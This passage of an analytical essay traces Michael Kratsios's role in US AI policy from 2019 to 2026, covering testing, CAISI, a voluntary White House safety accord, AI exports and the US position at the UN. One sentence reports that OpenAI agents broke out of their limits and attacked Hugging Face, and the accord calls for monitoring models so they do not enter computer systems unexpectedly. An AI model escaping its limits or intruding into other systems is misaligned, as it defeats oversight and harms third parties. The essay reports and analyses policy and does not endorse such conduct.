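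The plan would require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check who their customers are. It also recommended a DARPA programme on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), methods of controlling AI systems, and resistance to attack. The plan acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The programme returns to the explainability research of 2020 and adds research on control.

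However, the plan does not list loss of control among the national security risks, and it gives no agency the power to delay a release. In its response, Anthropic welcomed the research and the support for CAISI but wanted the government to require developers to publish their safety tests. That request is modest compared with licensing or a pause, and it would have fitted Kratsios's view that good policy needs evidence, since regulators can learn little from tests that companies keep to themselves.

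### Trustworthy AI in government after 2025

The 2020 order on government AI survived the change of emphasis. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration's AI website, lists it alongside the second-term orders. In April 2025 Russell Vought, again head of the White House budget office, told agencies to keep publishing inventories of their AI uses, a practice the 2020 order began. For "high-impact" uses, those that seriously affect people's rights or safety, he required testing before deployment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Vought took much of this structure from the Biden memorandum he was replacing, although his covering message was about removing barriers.

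Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" explicitly builds on the 2020 order. It requires the language models the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and it treats DEI as the main threat to both. The Action Plan likewise directed NIST to remove references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. In Trump's first term, the government had funded research on fairness as part of trustworthiness. In 2025 it still wanted trustworthy systems for its own use, but it regarded some work done in the name of fairness as a source of bias.

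### Trust and "speculative risks" in New Delhi

Kratsios tried to separate trust from safety in his New Delhi speech of February 2026. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) names uncertainty about regulation and a lack of trust as the two main limits on AI adoption in the United States. To earn that trust, he said, the country needed "regulatory and non-regulatory policy frameworks that safeguard the public interest". He had also spoken of public trust in Paris in 2019, but he did not present new rules there as a way to win it.

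He said the rules should protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property, and safeguard workers, families and communities. He did not list catastrophic risks. He said a focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition, entrenches leading companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He complained that too many international meetings kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and he warned against leaving AI unused for decades, as the world had done with nuclear power.

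The point about leading companies has some merit, because a large firm can pay for compliance more easily than a start-up can, but it depends on the rule. Biden's reporting threshold applied only to models so expensive to train that few start-ups could have built one.

The nuclear comparison supports Kratsios only in part. Exaggerated fear probably did keep some countries from building reactors they could have run safely. But the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl created much of that fear, and better safety practice might have prevented both. If trust limits adoption, as Kratsios argued, a serious AI accident would be one of the worst things that could happen to his policy. He would therefore need to show that the risks he called speculative are remote, which he did not try to do in New Delhi.

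### Mythos and the capacity to test

Within a few months, one of those risks had become a practical problem for the White House. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Kratsios discussed the model with the CNBC journalist Julia Boorstin in the spring of 2026, in the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*. He treated it mostly as an opportunity for defenders to find and repair the holes in government systems and critical infrastructure before an enemy found them.

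But Kratsios also said that the cyber risk "obviously is here now", and that later models might be as capable with biological or nuclear threats. The government therefore had to build the capacity to test models across many technical fields, which he said the administration's March framework for Congress had also proposed. At CSIS he had argued for testing as one duty among many, but now a real model had given him a reason to treat it as urgent. Waiting for evidence of harm, as he had advised in Paris, would have been too late here, because government systems had to be repaired before such a model reached the public.

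On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, and a directive on AI in the national security agencies followed that week. By the autumn the administration had a framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) noted that CAISI had a role in it. Kratsios had complained at CSIS about Biden's rules on testing before deployment, so the framework was a considerable change in what the government did, whoever was responsible for it.

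### "You can just stop"

Kratsios's public argument changed less. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their limits and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the industry needed to slow down and called for stronger regulation, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him. When Fox News asked Kratsios about such fears on 20 September, he replied that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can simply stop without being forced to. He added that the government had enough tools to deal with such problems and had used them before. His comments appear in 凤凰网科技's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider story.

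This is a fair test of sincerity, because the companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the technology they said frightened them. But it is weak policy. If one company stops, its rivals carry on, the danger remains, and the most worried developer loses its influence over the result. Amodei therefore asked for the whole industry to slow down. Kratsios applies the same reasoning to countries when he argues that the United States must stay ahead of China. A company can also be punished for holding back. Boorstin had reminded Kratsios in the spring that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models.

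Other officials took the same position that month. David Sacks held developers responsible for safety and thought the public alarm was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Gold (2026) wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, took a different position from Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

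### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, four days after Gold's column, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though the White House names SpaceX instead of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies made voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’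 executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The accord had no dates until the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The controls are to "monitor the alignment of models" in critical areas, so that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The White House, which in 2020 had worried about outsiders attacking AI systems, was by 2026 asking companies to guard against what the systems themselves might do.

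The accord is similar in form to the voluntary commitments that Scale AI and others made to Biden in 2023. Its auditors and board reviews are stronger than anything in those commitments, if the companies carry them out. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

### Kratsios's part in the new arrangements

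Kratsios attended the December meeting but did not lead it. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Trump had put the task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in October. Stan names the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, as chair and three other officials as vice chairs, and Kratsios is not among them. How much he contributed to the June order or to the text of the accord is unclear. He does have a formal role in a later step, a report on AI's risks that Trump has commissioned from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Kratsios and Sacks were appointed to co-chair in 2025.

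He may have more influence over testing. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited him and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage CAISI jointly around April 2026. Three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House and report to the two men. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The year before, Kratsios had told a senator that his office had no power over hiring at NIST, which includes CAISI.

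CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is poorly equipped for its new importance. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, without a public reason (Collins, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Critics said that political control might lead officials to alter or bury findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

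Both could turn out to be right. The centre has stopped publishing its research, which is a more immediate problem, and Congress began asking why in August. Kratsios had said at CSIS that he wanted the centre to share with the world how to measure a model, so that a bank could decide whether to trust one, but a bank cannot use research it has no access to.

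## Other countries: from shared principles to exporting American AI

The first Trump administration kept working with other governments on AI after the OECD adopted its principles in Paris and the G20 endorsed similar ones in June 2019. In May 2020 it agreed to join the Global Partnership on AI, a forum proposed by France and Canada in which experts and officials would study how to put such principles into practice. The administration had at first stayed out because it feared the partnership would produce restrictive rules.

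### Democratic principles as an answer to China

Kratsios gave his reasons for joining in the Wall Street Journal on 27 May 2020, the day before technology ministers from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, were due to agree to the launch. The opening paragraphs, republished as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), first describe AI's uses against the coronavirus and then turn to China. Kratsios wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using AI to find and punish critics of its pandemic response, and was giving people colour codes that determined who could go out. He argued that nations therefore faced "a stark choice about what vision of artificial intelligence will prevail". He saw the partnership as a way for democracies to shape the technology around fundamental rights and "shared values".

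In Paris, Kratsios warned about authoritarian governments without naming one. A year later, he gave rivalry with China as his reason for working with allies, so his concern about the rivalry predates 2025.

The two camps were less clearly divided than the article implied. China had welcomed the G20's principles in 2019 along with the other members. A government can endorse a non-binding text about human-centred AI and keep surveilling its citizens, so endorsement is a poorer way to tell democracies from their rivals than membership of a partnership that chooses who joins.

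### From "leadership" to "dominance"

At a White House summit with industry in May 2018, Kratsios promised that the United States would remain the global leader in AI. Trump used "leadership" in the title of his 2019 order, but in January 2025 the stated goal became "dominance".

By September 2025 Kratsios was also using "dominance" to describe the AI policy of Trump's first term. His written statement for a Senate hearing, *AI've Got a Plan* (Kratsios, 2025), described the AI Action Plan as furthering "the first steps President Trump took for American AI dominance in 2018". He identified those steps as the American AI Initiative, which Trump created in February 2019. Kratsios had given the right date at CSIS six weeks earlier. The word "dominance" makes two administrations' policies sound like a single campaign, which matters more than the wrong date.

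That account is partly true, since the 2019 order already aimed to open foreign markets to American AI companies. But Kratsios also told his CSIS audience that the first strategy focused mainly on leadership in research and development. The 2025 goal adds a second measure, the share of the world that uses American systems. According to the administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards. By that measure, a country can lead in research and still not dominate if other countries build and use their own systems.

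Kratsios still uses the older word alongside "dominance", and his Senate statement contains both. He told the senators that America's comfortable lead of 2020 had shrunk significantly by 2024. In July 2026 he warned a House committee that technological dominance "cannot be taken for granted", because the United States "no longer stands alone as an industrial and scientific superpower", according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026).

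### The Huawei lesson

Kratsios traces the plan to export AI to a failure during the first Trump administration. He told the CSIS audience that he had spent "far too much time" trying to persuade foreign ministers to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that Washington considered a security risk. He thought Western equipment was better, but many ministers still did not want it. He said this was because the United States had been unable to create the "packages" needed to sell it abroad.

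He believed the stakes were higher with AI because governments would feed tax files, health records and even campsite permit applications into AI models, and it would be a huge problem if those models did not come from America. He also thought the United States was in a stronger position than it had been against Huawei, because this time it had its own product to offer.

His interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked why American AI companies needed help when customers were already queuing for their products. Kratsios replied that a large American company employs people to make cloud providers and model developers compete for its business, whereas a foreign technology minister may want AI without knowing which parts to buy. He added that many buyers also need finance.

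The point about finance is the stronger one. A cloud company could deal with the complexity by selling a complete package, but it cannot easily provide cheap public credit or insure a buyer against political upheaval. Without such credit and insurance, a better product may still lose to a cheaper Chinese one.

### How the export programme works

Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program on 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out. The Commerce Department runs it, with help from OSTP and the State Department. Companies propose packages, and the government decides which to support. In a speech to Asia-Pacific ministers in South Korea that August, Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, listed what a package would contain:

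- chips, servers, data-centre storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models and programs
- security and cybersecurity systems
- applications for particular uses, such as farming, health care or transport

Suppose a health ministry wants an AI assistant for its clinics that works in the national language. Under the programme, a group of American companies could offer it the data centre, model and application together. The ministry could adapt the model using its own records, without sending them abroad. If it could not pay at once, a federal agency might lend it the money, guarantee a private loan or take a stake in the project.

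Kratsios said at CSIS that two of the agencies involved, the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, knew how to finance an aircraft or a port but were not used to computing. In New Delhi in February 2026, he announced that both had started AI programmes, as had two other federal agencies and a new World Bank fund. He also announced a scheme to include partner countries' companies in the packages, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of Peace Corps volunteers to help governments use the technology.

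He presented all this to the summit as a way for countries to achieve sovereignty, saying of American suppliers, "They build it; it's yours." He argued that no country could build every part of an AI system alone, so a sensible government would buy the best parts now while its own companies developed theirs.

This is probably good advice for a small country, because the alternative may be to wait years for something worse. But a country that owns its data centre still needs replacement chips and new models, and the US government controls the export of the best chips. In South Korea, Kratsios had offered American property rights and even America's "endless lawsuits" as safeguards for a buyer's sovereignty. Those might help in a dispute with a supplier, but they would be much less useful if a future president decided to stop the supply.

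### "Promote and protect"

At a Milken Institute conference in May 2025, Kratsios said American technology policy had two halves, "promote" and "protect" (Nextgov, *Inside OSTP's 'promote' and 'protect' science and tech strategy*). To promote American technology, the government would direct its research spending of $150 billion to $170 billion a year towards the fields that matter most for national security, remove regulations, and get the rest of the world to run on American AI. To protect it, the government would use "simple and strict export controls", making chips and frontier models available to allies while keeping them from China and Russia.

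Kratsios was more specific at CSIS. He said the most advanced chips should stay out of China, along with the machines for making them, which the first Trump administration had restricted. For chips sold elsewhere, he proposed counting them to confirm they were still there, requiring data-centre operators to verify their customers, and watching for very large training runs. Allen cited a Financial Times report that more than a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China that year. Kratsios answered that people worried too much about physical smuggling, because racks of AI chips weigh tons. His answer was incomplete, because a smuggler can divert chips before anyone installs them in a rack.

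The export controls have also been more complicated than Kratsios wanted. Trump repealed Biden's "diffusion" rule, which had capped chip exports country by country and put India in a second tier. But he let Nvidia apply to sell China the H20, a chip with reduced capabilities, and officials had to weigh each application separately. In December 2025 he agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200.

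Chip controls cannot prevent every kind of copying. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a cheaper one on the answers. In South Korea, Kratsios had called American models and discoveries the foundation of rival systems. In New Delhi, he said American companies could recognise "the tell-tale signs of American innovation" in competitors' supposed breakthroughs. In April 2026, the White House issued a memorandum on Chinese copying of American models.

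The goal of spreading American AI abroad conflicts with the goal of keeping rivals from copying it. The more people who can use American models, the more chances a rival has to copy them, and the administration also encourages developers to release open models that anyone can download. Kratsios has argued that good open models may set industry standards and that foreign governments need them for sensitive data. Both points are reasonable, but they imply accepting that wide adoption will lead to some copying.

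### The refusal at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel would assess evidence and the dialogue would give governments a place to talk, but neither had regulatory power.

Kratsios addressed the Security Council on 24 September, the day before the dialogue's launch. He said the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). His alternative was "the independence and sovereignty of nations", supported by deals and diplomacy, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He invited the Council's members to join in, and offered to help allies and trading partners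 build their own systems with American technology.

China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke just before Kratsios. Ma wanted the UN to play the central role and criticised "high fences around a small yard", a phrase associated with American export controls. Denmark's representative, who spoke after Kratsios, supported a cohesive global framework. Sierra Leone's foreign minister had earlier asked for a framework to limit the power that a few countries and companies held over everyone else. An offer to sell American AI would not settle that concern and might add to it.

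Analysts disagreed about the speech. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised its "respectful but firm tone" and agreed with its main point, that the UN would not dictate American policy. Laura Caroli and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, noted that the United States was alone in pushing back, when it could have treated the dialogue as an easy diplomatic gesture. They thought its opposition made the dialogue less relevant and left a leadership gap that China was ready to fill.

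Their argument about China appeals to an aim Kratsios himself stated in 2020, when he wanted democracies to work together so that China's vision would not prevail. If the United States leaves a forum to others and China gains influence there as a result, leaving works against that aim. He could reply that standards follow the products people use, so exports will matter more than meetings. That may be true of technical standards, but it is harder to believe about rules for weapons or surveillance, which a government can adopt whichever company supplies its chips.

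He made the same case to the Council a year later, on 23 September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked its members to agree on safeguards. Kratsios answered that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Trump had rejected "globalist" control of AI the day before (Datoc, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, 2026), so Kratsios was stating the president's policy, whether or not he agreed with it. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, sided with the companies and said Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it led the G20 in 2027. China's ambassador warned against "digital hegemony".

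### A refusal and a signature in New Delhi

In New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Kratsios went further than he had at the UN, where he had objected to international bodies asserting control. He now rejected global governance of AI altogether, arguing that governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. He advised governments against international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

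Common Dreams' *US Opposes AI Rules* reported that the United States would apparently not sign the summit's closing declaration, but it signed the next day. The National's *New global AI declaration 86 countries including UAE back framework in India* (2026) named the United States among the first signatories, and MeriTalk noted that China, Russia and Iran had also signed.

Reports of the number of signatories differ mainly because more countries joined later. On 21 February there were 88 signatories: 86 countries and two international organisations. By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

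The declaration calls "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to building trust and getting the most benefit from the technology. It contains no concrete commitments, GDN Online reported, though it draws attention to several voluntary schemes. It also mentions respect for national sovereignty, which suited the American position. Washington also had a reason to please India, which during the summit joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

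Signing the declaration did not contradict Kratsios's rejection of central control, since the declaration creates none. But it also commits nobody to anything, which makes it close to the "purely symbolic" effort he had told governments to avoid the day before.

### What remains of the OECD principles

The Action Plan names the OECD in a list with the UN, the G7, the G20 and other bodies that have proposed frameworks for AI. Kratsios and his co-authors wrote that the United States supported "likeminded nations working together" in line with shared values. But they complained that "too many of these efforts" had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies (quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). They did not say which complaint applied to the OECD or single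 out its AI principles.

The United States still appears to be formally committed to those principles. The OECD was not among the 66 international organisations that Trump ordered the country to leave in January 2026. But US domestic policy partly contradicts the principles. Their 2024 revision covers misinformation, which NIST was to drop from its own guide to AI risks under the Action Plan. Kratsios cited his OECD work to senators in early 2025, but did not mention the organisation in his speeches in South Korea, New York and New Delhi.

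Kratsios may not have changed his mind between 2019, when he supported voluntary principles among like-minded states, and 2025, when he rejected central control by an international body. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* gives roughly this reading of the American position at the UN. Later events give it some support. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected a global framework and in the same speech launched a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a meeting of the Pax Silica countries, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

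The distinction does not cover every case. China, Russia and Iran are not like-minded, yet the United States signed the New Delhi Declaration alongside them, and it had earlier joined China in welcoming the G20 principles. By October 2026 the United States also had a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN dialogue, which Kratsios singled out for criticism in New Delhi, is not centralised control either, because it has no controlling power.

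Kratsios came closest to explaining that last case in September 2026, when he told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On that view, a harmless forum is objectionable because of what it might become. The worry has some basis, since the OECD's privacy guidelines, also non-binding, became a basis for many countries' laws. But the AI principles he endorsed in Paris could have led to laws in the same way.
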